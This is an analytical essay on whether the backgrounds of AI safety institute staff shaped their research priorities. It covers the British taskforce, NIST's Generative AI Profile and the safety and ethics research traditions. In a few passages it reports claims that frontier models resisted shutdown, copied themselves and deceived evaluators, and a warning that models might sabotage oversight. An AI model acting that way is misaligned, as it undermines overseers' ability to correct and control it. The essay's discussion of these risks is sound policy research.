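# How Staff Backgrounds Shaped the Research Priorities of Government AI Safety Institutes

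## The institutes, their staff and the question of influence

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the harms they could cause. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have since set up their own. The institutes work mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their central activity is evaluation, in which researchers give a model a series of tasks and record what it does, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network.

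*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as one type. All three do research, help to develop standards and cooperate with counterparts abroad. None of them is a regulator, so they cannot fine a company or keep a model off the market. Their remits do not cover everything AI does in their countries either, so somebody has to choose which risks to work on.

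Some of the institutes recruited from the safety community, the network of researchers, funders and organisations that formed around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Part of this community has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and many of whose members rank AI catastrophe as a top priority. A central worry in the community is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Araujo and colleagues reported that critics complained the institutes had specialised too much and might neglect fairness and bias. The recruits may have set the agenda, but the hiring and the complaint do not establish that they did. A government that already feared loss of control would have hired such people and picked such topics anyway, in which case the recruits changed little.

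### From a taskforce to a network

Government AI safety institutes followed a British model. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had spoken publicly about AI risk, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute that month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards.

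Japan followed in February 2024. The European Union opened its AI Office at about the same time, a much stronger body that enforces the EU's AI Act and has one unit for safety. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre in May 2024. Canada, which had announced C$50 million for its institute in April, opened it in November 2024. South Korea opened its institute the same month, and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that month too. France was among the network's first members and created its national institute, INESIA, in early 2025.

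The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, and in 2026 the acronym became CAISSI.

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues estimated that the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. In a group that small, a single senior appointment, such as that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at the US institute, can change much of the research programme.

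In the founding declaration, the governments at Bletchley attributed the special dangers of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation. The declaration calls for AI that is human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, so an official who wanted to study discrimination could have found some support there. But it included control from the start and did not list bias among the special dangers of frontier AI.

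### Two research traditions

People who study the harms of AI fall roughly into two traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the one centred on catastrophe and loss of control to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more capable than humans. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a list of technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot check in full. The others concern harmful side effects, safe exploration and behaviour in conditions that differ from training. Research on alignment and AI control grew out of this list. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend,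 while control research aims to keep systems safe to use even if they are not aligned.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) says that researchers in this tradition need to demonstrate an absence. Most AI researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance, but an alignment researcher wants to show that a system will not do something disastrous even once, when the system may be concealing its behaviour from the people testing it. Someone with this training who joins a testing body will naturally look for rare, extreme failures.

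The AI safety field recruits mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some philosophers, according to Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She said recruits enter through campus groups, reading lists, fellowships, boot camps, and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement. Much of the research appears first on web forums, without peer review. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field had no independent conference at the time, only workshops and panels at the big machine learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field as a separate intellectual ecosystem built outside the universities.

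Philanthropists funded much of the research on AI safety. According to Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the foundation Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, so the foundation set out to create it. This makes the institutes harder to study, because a government that wanted specialists in loss of control over AI in 2023 had few places to look outside the community whose influence is in question.

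The other tradition studies bias and social harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, misinformation, privacy loss and consumer harm. Ahmed's examples are a hiring program that learned from the CVs of white men from elite universities, and face recognition software that leads the police to arrest the wrong person. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the founding dates of the tradition's organisations: a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 and the AI Now Institute in 2017. A large annual conference now covers the workshop's concerns. Like the first tradition, this one draws on computer science, but it also draws on law, anthropology, sociology and campaigning groups. Its members publish in peer-reviewed proceedings and social science journals.

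AI ethics also has internal hierarchies. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with technologists, found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, while work grounded in people's lived experience did not. A government laboratory could easily add numerical work, such as measuring differences in error rates between groups, to its testing programme, but interviews with people wronged by a welfare algorithm would fit less easily.

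The word "safety" could cover both subjects. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On that view, a bias audit is safety research. They found the view in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk, and bibliometric studies find that researchers on each side mostly co-author papers within their own group. A third subject, misuse, does not belong wholly to either side. It means deliberately using AI to cause harm, through cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud. Safety researchers worry about AI-assisted bioweapons, but so do intelligence agencies and public health officials unfamiliar with the safety community's writing. An institute's focus on testing for cyber and biological weapons risks is therefore much weaker evidence of that community's influence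 than a focus on alignment research.

### The safety community as an epistemic community

Political scientists call a group of experts who shape policy through their knowledge an epistemic community. Peter Haas gave the term its standard meaning in 1992, defining it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members share beliefs about what causes what and what matters morally, agree on what counts as good evidence, and have a common policy project. The shared beliefs distinguish an epistemic community from a profession, whose members can have the same training but opposite politics.

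Belfield took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which these groups tend to persuade governments:

1. The issue is uncertain and has public attention.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has respected quantitative data, concerns technical systems, and has aims that fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts step in at an early or technocratic stage.
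5. They look credible, and are more cohesive and certain than their rivals.

A new research institute in 2023 suited the safety community on several of these. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and few officials could confidently predict what the next model would do. The institutes had no settled procedures, so anyone who joined early could help write them. The bias researchers had better data, though. Belfield's example of respected quantitative data was measurements of bias and error in machine learning systems, and nobody could produce a comparable figure for catastrophic loss of control, which had not happened. He also grouped fairness campaigners and safety researchers together as AI researchers, so his paper cannot explain why a government would listen to one more than the other.

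*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the safety community alone. It is an ethnography in the broad sense, describing how the group recruits members and produces knowledge. The study began in 2022 with the people and projects supported by the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then giving large sums to the field. It then examines four places where the community does its work: online community-building (web forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions.

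They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, existential risk and concern for the far future, had merged into one epistemic community in which recruitment and research support each other. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take careers advice from 80,000 Hours, join an AI company, and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the forums that first drew them in. Members then spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and the researchers argue that this secures the community a lasting voice in debates about AI. Ahmed told Overthink that the 80,000 Hours job board had come to list UK government posts alongside jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

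This research is valuable evidence about recruitment but weak evidence about influence inside an institute, since it began before any of the institutes existed. Having members in a policy organisation shows that a community has access, but not what the organisation would have decided without them. Ahmed and colleagues also say that they leave parallel communities aside, which makes it hard to tell how unusual their findings are. Bias researchers also have fellowships, conferences and mentors, and most academic fields recruit and train new members in similar ways.

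There are also reasons to question the paper's independence. Ahmed is an open critic of the field, and said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that a "pretty niche set of ideas" had taken up policymakers' imaginations. The paper appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). Its co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that contributors reviewed one another's papers. The other editor, Jacob Metcalf, defended the arrangement, saying that he wanted a more supportive process because earlier reviewers had objected that some of the papers were too negative about computing researchers or generalised about them. These concerns don't affect plain facts, such as which jobs a website listed, but they do affect the judgement that the community is a single coherent group, because a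 sympathetic reviewer is less likely to question it.

There is also evidence that this community is not entirely coherent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found the field split on important questions. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such views was greater than the interviewer expected. Ahmed herself has met people who wear effective altruism merchandise while denying that they are effective altruists. Knowing that a recruit comes from this community gives some indication of their likely research interests, but it is far from enough to infer the agenda.

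Some commentators have claimed more than the evidence supports. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the ethnography as evidence of a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, was more careful. He treated a US Senate roadmap's section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of the community's political relevance, but left open how much the community had achieved.

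### What different staff would have changed

The question is whether an institute with the same political leaders, mandate and budget, but different staff, would have done less work on loss of control, autonomy and alignment, and more on bias and consumer harms.

The answer depends on who would have been hired instead. If a government had hired scholars from the bias tradition, its institute's priorities might have been very different. If it had hired cybersecurity specialists from the intelligence services, alignment research might have shrunk without any increase in work on bias. Measurement scientists like those NIST already employed would have been more interested in whether a test gives the same result twice. Critics usually have the bias scholars in mind, but a security-minded government was at least as likely to have hired the cybersecurity specialists. Whether staff backgrounds led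 to more work on loss of control is therefore a separate question from whether they led to less work on bias.

Staff could influence an institute's priorities in several ways. The most direct is choosing topics. A minister asks for work on dangerous models, and a team leader decides whether to start with autonomy or biology. Skills can have the same effect without anyone pushing an opinion. A researcher who has already built a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer can build a better one quickly, but would have to start from nothing on a test for discrimination in benefit decisions. An institute under pressure to publish will tend to do the work its staff already know how to do. Staff also frame risks for ministers, who cannot judge technical claims themselves and depend on someone to tell them which results are alarming. Finally, staff shape recruitment, because they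 know whom to call, sit on the interview panels, and read CVs from their own field more generously than those from fields they have never worked in. Since each group of recruits then helps choose the next, the first few appointments may matter more than the many that follow.

Other explanations, however, make the staff nearly irrelevant. Leaders may already have believed in the danger, or the formal mandate may have determined the priorities. Other agencies may already have been dealing with bias. Araujo and colleagues defend the narrow focus by arguing that sectoral regulators are better placed to deal with AI's effects across the economy, while a dedicated body keeps up with the frontier. AI companies also have influence, because an institute without regulatory powers can test an unreleased model only on terms the developer accepts.

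### The selection problem and four tests

Leaders' beliefs are the biggest obstacle to telling whether staff shaped an institute's agenda. Consider a hypothetical group of ten governments, five with ministers who fear loss of control of AI and five with ministers who do not. The five worried ministers write this fear into their institutes' mandates and hire from the safety community, because its members take the fear seriously. The other five do neither. Staff backgrounds would match agendas perfectly across the ten institutes, even if every researcher did only what the minister asked. This is called the selection problem. The leader's belief produces both the staff and the agenda, so the two correlate without either causing the other.

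Self-selection among applicants also makes it harder to tell how much staff shaped an institute's priorities. People who fear catastrophe apply to a body that has promised to work on it, while people who study welfare algorithms look elsewhere. Ministers' beliefs may not be wholly separate from the AI safety community either, since some of its members may have persuaded them through books, newspapers or private meetings. That would be influence by the community, but not by an institute's staff.

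A correlation therefore cannot settle the question, however many institutes it covers. It helps to look for cases where the leader's wishes and the staff's interests differ, and there are four tests for this.

The timing test compares when a priority was set with when the staff arrived. If a minister's speech or a founding document set a priority before the first researcher started work, the researchers did not cause it as staff. The test is better at ruling out influence than at proving it. Models improved fast in these years, so a shift towards autonomy after a wave of hiring might reflect the new models as much as the new staff. The result can also depend on the starting date chosen. The Bletchley declaration came before nearly everything the British institute did if the institute is dated from its founding in November 2023, but some months into the project if it is dated from the taskforce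 of April 2023.

The persistence test is whether priorities survived a change of political leader. It can be applied in both the UK and the US, where voters replaced the governing party in July 2024 and November 2024 respectively. If the new leaders care less about loss of control but work on it continues, the old leaders' beliefs cannot fully explain that work. Staff influence may not explain it either, since multi-year budgets and agreements with companies also outlast a change of leader. The opposite result would be easier to interpret, because if the staff stay and the priority disappears with the minister, it probably depended on the minister.

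Contrast means comparing institutes with similar mandates but different staff. It comes closest to showing what an institute would have researched if it had hired differently. But there are perhaps a dozen institutes in the world, and they also differ in budget, language, domestic industry and parent ministry. An institute with twelve staff, for example, may skip alignment research because it lacks the resources.

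The fingerprint test is whether an institute's agenda contains specific problems that its recruits had worked on before. A prime minister can ask for research on losing control of AI, but it is hard to imagine one asking for research on scalable oversight. If an institute takes up a narrow problem on which a recruit had published a year earlier, and on which few others worked, the recruit is the obvious source. The test is also practical because publications are on record, whereas membership of a movement is vague and people sometimes disown it. However, it can detect influence only over specific problems, not over the choice of a broad subject. If an institute's priorities pass the fingerprint test but fail the timing test, its staff probably chose the problems within a subject that ministers had already chosen.

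## NIST's Generative AI Profile as a comparison

One way to judge what recruits from the safety community changed is to read a government document on AI risk that other people wrote. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, lists the risks of generative AI and suggests what organisations can do about them. The eight people it credits were NIST staff and guest researchers who worked through the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, not the US AI Safety Institute. Their list is a rough guide to what an institute might have worked on if measurement and standards staff had led it.

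### How NIST wrote the profile

The profile builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers identifying where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers acting on the results. Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents what it finds.

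NIST also listed the characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Bias was therefore a separate category before anyone at NIST began work on generative AI, while loss of control would have had to fit under "safe".

NIST's staff had considered catastrophic risks in an earlier concept paper, but the framework's first draft left out the passage on them. GovAI, an Oxford research organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, pointed this out in its comments on the draft. It asked NIST to restore the passage, arguing that even unlikely catastrophes deserve attention because of their size.

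A profile applies the framework to one technology or setting. In June 2023 NIST invited volunteers to join a public working group on generative AI, where they could help develop a profile. Four months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. The order made work that NIST had already begun compulsory and urgent. Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) mentions a six-month deadline from the White House.

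The working group limited itself to four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (recording where content came from and whether AI made it). NIST asked the public for information in December 2023, released a draft on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and published the final version on 26 July. The draft had over 400 suggested actions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, and the final version has 212. The law firm Hunton counted twelve risks in the draft, and the final version also has twelve.

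### The twelve risks

NIST tagged each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Most actions have more than one tag, so the numbers in the table add up to 430 rather than 212, the number of actions. The grouping in the first column is not NIST's.

| Group | Risk | What it covers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and misuse | Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | 51 |
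| | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 31 |
| Bias and social harms | Information integrity | Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes | 73 |
| | Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, needless aversion to it, or emotional attachment | 58 |
| | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output | 57 |
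| | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, stereotypes, advice on self-harm or crime | 31 |
| | Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it | 29 |
| | Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
| | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic images of child abuse, intimate images made without consent | 14 |
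| | Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | 4 |
| Technical reliability | Value chain and component integration | Flawed or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers | 36 |
| | Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently | 18 |

Under this sorting, two risks concern catastrophe and misuse, eight bias and social harms, and two technical reliability. The eight bias and social harm risks account for 294 of the 430 tags, or 68%.

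Some of these placements are debatable. People spread disinformation, incite violence and make abusive images deliberately, so all three could count as misuse, and moving them would change the split to five, five and two. In a footnote, NIST suggested a different sorting, adapted from a British-sponsored scientific report on advanced AI. That sorting has five technical risks (including harmful bias), six kinds of misuse and three societal risks, with data privacy under all three headings. The weight of social harms therefore depends a good deal on who sorts the risks. Loss of control is not among the twelve risks, however they are sorted.

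### Weapons, bias and loss of control

The suggested actions on bias are the most concrete of those on the three subjects. They include using particular benchmarks, such as Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, to test whether a model links certain jobs to men. They also include statistical measures such as demographic parity, which holds when a system gives different groups a favourable result at the same rate, and equalised odds, which holds when its error rates are the same across groups. The profile also suggests that organisations test systems with members of the affected groups, check whether the training data covers those groups, and work out what share of the data is synthetic. Thirteen of the actions are tagged only with bias.

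All 31 actions tagged for CBRN weapons also carry at least one other risk tag. Many are general, such as setting minimum performance thresholds or agreeing a policy on acceptable use, and would help against several risks at once. A few are specific: developers should have a test plan in place before they build highly capable models, then check periodically whether the model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks. They should also bring in national security professionals when a system may raise such risks, and review training data for weapons information and remove it where appropriate. These actions describe what an organisation should have in place but not how to run the test, whereas the actions on bias include named metrics.

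The profile has no tag for autonomy or loss of control. The closest match is a set of five actions about stopping a system. Under these, organisations should have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable, make sure they can deactivate a system, set criteria for doing so, decide whom to notify of an incident that meets those criteria, and tell users what is happening. These steps would be useful if a model began acting against its operators' intentions, but they treat deactivation as an administrative matter, and none involves testing whether a model would resist deactivation or conceal what it was doing. The phrase "autonomous agents" appears once among the actions, in a list of security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. Under another action, organisations record when a human overrides a model's decision, but the purpose is to find out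 whether the override related to content provenance.

NIST explained the gap by saying that it had confined the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". That is a reasonable rule for a standards agency, but NIST did not apply it strictly. It kept weapons on the list even though it cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, and acknowledged that some of the weapons-related capabilities it described were beyond existing tools. A lack of evidence therefore cannot be the whole reason NIST left out loss of control.

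### How far the comparison holds

The executive order explains some of the profile's contents. It required a companion to the 2023 framework, so any author would have had to cover bias and privacy, which increased the share of social harms. The order also made weapons and cyberattacks more prominent. It defined the most powerful models partly by three dangers they could pose: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The profile covers only the first two. NIST quoted the technical half of the definition in a footnote but left out the dangers. The definition mainly served other parts of the order, so NIST did not have to cover all three, but a drafter who wanted to include loss of control could have cited the order.

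Outside commenters pushed in the opposite direction. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes Amazon and the American Bankers Association, but also Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, mentions that GovAI commented too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which works on biological threats, also commented.

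The clearest request came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) asked for a separate category for misalignment. MIRI (2024) conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious risk, but warned that later ones might sabotage security systems to reduce oversight or secretly copy themselves elsewhere. NIST did not add the category. Any distortion from outside pressure should have made loss of control more prominent than NIST's staff would have made it alone, so its absence is stronger evidence of the staff's own priorities. The episode also suggests that outside commenters influence a document much less than the people who draft it.

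The biggest weakness of this comparison is that the profile served a different purpose from a testing institute's work. NIST wrote it for banks, hospitals, employers and software firms as well as AI developers. A bank can check whether its chatbot treats some customers worse than others, but it can do very little to stop a developer's next model from escaping control. NIST therefore had a strong reason to focus on bias over loss of control, and the same staff might have chosen differently if they had been testing unreleased models. Some of the gap could also reflect a division of labour, since the US institute was drafting its own guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1. But MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted that this guidance also left misalignment for later.

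The working group's choice of themes also distorts the tag counts. Content provenance was one of its four themes, and dozens of actions about watermarks, metadata and the origin of data carry the information integrity tag. The 73 actions with that tag are therefore poor evidence that NIST considered misinformation the greatest danger of generative AI.

The drafters were not a neutral baseline either. Reva Schwartz and Patrick Hall, two of the eight people credited, had co-written NIST's 2022 report on identifying and managing bias in AI, and the profile draws on that report when it discusses bias. The fingerprint test therefore gives a positive result for the other research tradition. That makes the profile a worse guide to what staff without a prior interest would have written, but it supports the broader idea that people put into government documents what they already know how to do.

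The profile's omission of loss of control is still informative despite most of these objections, though the difference in audience weakens it as evidence. Standards staff in 2024 left the risk out even though a presidential text mentioned it and they had been directly asked to include it. The profile's emphasis on bias is much less informative, because the framework, the audience and the drafters' own backgrounds all favoured it. The profile includes weapons and cyberattacks even though its drafting team did not come from the safety community, so an institute's work on those risks doesn't need to be explained by its hiring.

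The profile's omission of loss of control also reflects when it was written. NIST said in 2024 that later versions might add risks as evidence appeared. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, told NIST that frontier models had resisted shutdown, replicated themselves and behaved deceptively in structured evaluations, and that such concerns were no longer speculative. The same staff applying the same rule two years later might have included loss of control, so comparing the 2024 profile with an institute's 2026 research agenda would be unfair.

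### The instruction to revise the framework

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the 2023 framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction does not mention the profile, but if NIST applied it there too, it would affect three of the twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. More than half of the profile's 212 actions are tagged with at least one of those three.

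NIST accepted the task, and its March 2026 slides (NIST, 2026) list it beside work on national security evaluations and tests of Chinese models for censorship. The revision has been slow. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that the framework was being revised, and in August another NIST site still listed the new version as in progress. By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction, NIST had apparently not released a revised draft, and the 2023 text remained in place.

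The references to bias have therefore outlasted the administration that favoured them, at least on paper. This apparently positive result on the persistence test is weak evidence that staff defended the subject. NIST took over a year to move from a concept paper to the first framework, and a slow revision would leave the old wording in place whatever its staff wanted.

NIST's newer work, which follows the Action Plan, is a better sign of its direction. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on managing incidents that NIST published in November; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". A week later NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against AI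 agents, with comments open until 18 December. A White House directive on incident response has thus brought unintended actions by AI systems, which had no category in the 2024 profile, into NIST's work.

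## British prime ministers' beliefs about AI risk

The simplest alternative to staff influence is that political leaders wanted work on extreme risks and hired people to do it. This is a strong explanation because a prime minister controls the budget, the mandate and the senior appointments. Britain is a good place to test it because Rishi Sunak's government launched its taskforce in 2023 with almost no researchers, so ministers' early requests are fairly easy to tell apart from the staff's own ideas. The institute has since worked under two more prime ministers, Keir Starmer from July 2024 and Andy Burnham from July 2026.

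### From adoption to safety in 2023

The taskforce was at first mainly a plan to help Britain build and use AI. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, ministers said they would spend the money on infrastructure for large AI models and on public service procurement, with the first pilots within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to adopt it. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned catastrophe or loss of control.

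Sunak's public language changed within a month. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and that the companies agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers made safety research a key focus for the months before Britain's AI safety summit and said AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models.

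When Hogarth called for applicants, he wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". A user of the Effective Altruism Forum shared his message in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Eight weeks earlier, ministers had intended to spend the same £100 million on infrastructure and procurement.

Most of the researchers joined after Hogarth arrived in June, when the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. By 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, it had recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was joining as research director. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic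 working on alignment, was helping to plan the research programme.

| Subject | First announced (2023) | Frontier AI researchers in the department |
|---|---|---|
| AI in public services, national capability | 24 April | One at most |
| Safety and reliability, to win public trust | 24 April | One at most |
| "Existential threats", in talks with companies | 24 May | One |
| Safety research before the summit | 18 June | One |
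| Testing for cyber and biological dangers | 7 September | A growing team |
| Testing for autonomous replication | 7 September | A growing team |
| Social evaluations | 7 September | A growing team |

The timing suggests that politicians, rather than research staff, chose safety as the taskforce's broad subject. Ministers had turned the taskforce towards safety, and Sunak was discussing existential threats with company heads, before it had a research team that could have persuaded them. The researcher Rajkumar is a small exception. Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's investments in AI safety, so he may have had considerable influence while the priorities were still changing.

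Ministers' influence is harder to see in some of what was announced in September. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are natural subjects for security officials, who held three of the seven seats on the taskforce's first advisory board. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help, was a much narrower concern. The taskforce's partner on this work, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability. Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals took its name, sat on the advisory board. None of the government's announcements between April and June had mentioned such a test, which suggests that the idea came from the safety community.

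The same progress report shows that the taskforce gave some early attention to social harms, which complicates the complaint that they were neglected. Although it was hiring heavily from safety organisations, the taskforce also brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on the governance of new technology, to help develop social evaluations.

The taskforce's advisers and researchers had been at work for weeks before the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, so the summit declaration is weaker evidence of what ministers wanted on their own than the June announcement is. Britain also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to chair an international report on the science of frontier AI. Bengio already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, so one of its advisers would oversee the evidence presented to other governments.

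### Hogarth and Clifford

Two months before his appointment, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, warning of a machine that could be "beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy humanity. He called alignment an unsolved problem that hardly anyone was working on. By his count, the leading AI laboratories employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers in 2021, who made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. He had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. In the essay, he suggested allowing work on "God-like" AI only inside one highly secure facility and banning it everywhere else.

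Hogarth described the dispute between people who feared catastrophe and people who studied existing harms such as bias, and argued for tackling both problems at once. He was also an investor with a stake in Anthropic, so he does not neatly fit the description of a safety researcher entering government. Before taking the post, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

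Sunak's government either shared Hogarth's fears about AI or was comfortable with them when it appointed him to run its AI taskforce. It announced the appointment and the new focus on safety research on the same day, so the public dates don't show whether Sunak chose Hogarth to carry out an existing plan or Hogarth helped to shape the plan while they discussed the job. The announcement stressed his commercial experience and contacts and did not mention his essay.

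Matt Clifford was involved even earlier. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired the government research funder ARIA. From April 2023 he advised the prime minister and technology secretary on developing the taskforce until they found a chair. He then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. He therefore had access to Sunak's government throughout the months when its priorities changed.

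Clifford's roles don't show what he advised. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how Clifford could remain chair of ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Her question about conflicts of interest in 2026 is fair, but it isn't evidence that he was promoting Anthropic's views in 2023.

### Where Sunak's beliefs came from

If the safety community had already persuaded Sunak, his beliefs would not be a separate explanation. The community was trying to reach politicians that spring. The pause letter appeared in March and had more than 1,800 signatures by the time Hogarth wrote his essay. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By September the center was a partner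 of the taskforce, and at least one of its former staff had joined the taskforce's team. Civil servants were also consulting widely. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew on more than 50 experts between April and September for a government paper on the risks of frontier AI.

The extinction warning came out after Sunak's meeting with the company heads, so it cannot explain the words "existential threats" in their joint statement, but it could have encouraged the turn to safety research in June. The press sometimes mentioned the two events together. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023), for example, described the taskforce's work as coming "amid warnings from experts". Such wording is much weaker evidence than an official saying that one event led to the other.

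Sunak's own account suggests that the companies influenced his beliefs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the May meeting. Sunak recalled the three executives telling him there that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. This is direct testimony about his beliefs, but he gave it three years later, about an institute he was proud of, and the taskforce was already a month old by the time of the meeting. He remembered hearing about consequences for government, jobs and national security, while only the 2023 statement mentions existential threats.

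Some heads of AI companies shared the safety community's fears. Hogarth's essay quotes Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". But company heads also had commercial reasons to influence how governments regulated AI, and the taskforce depended on them for access to unreleased models. If they changed Sunak's mind, neither the future institute's staff nor the safety community should get all the credit.

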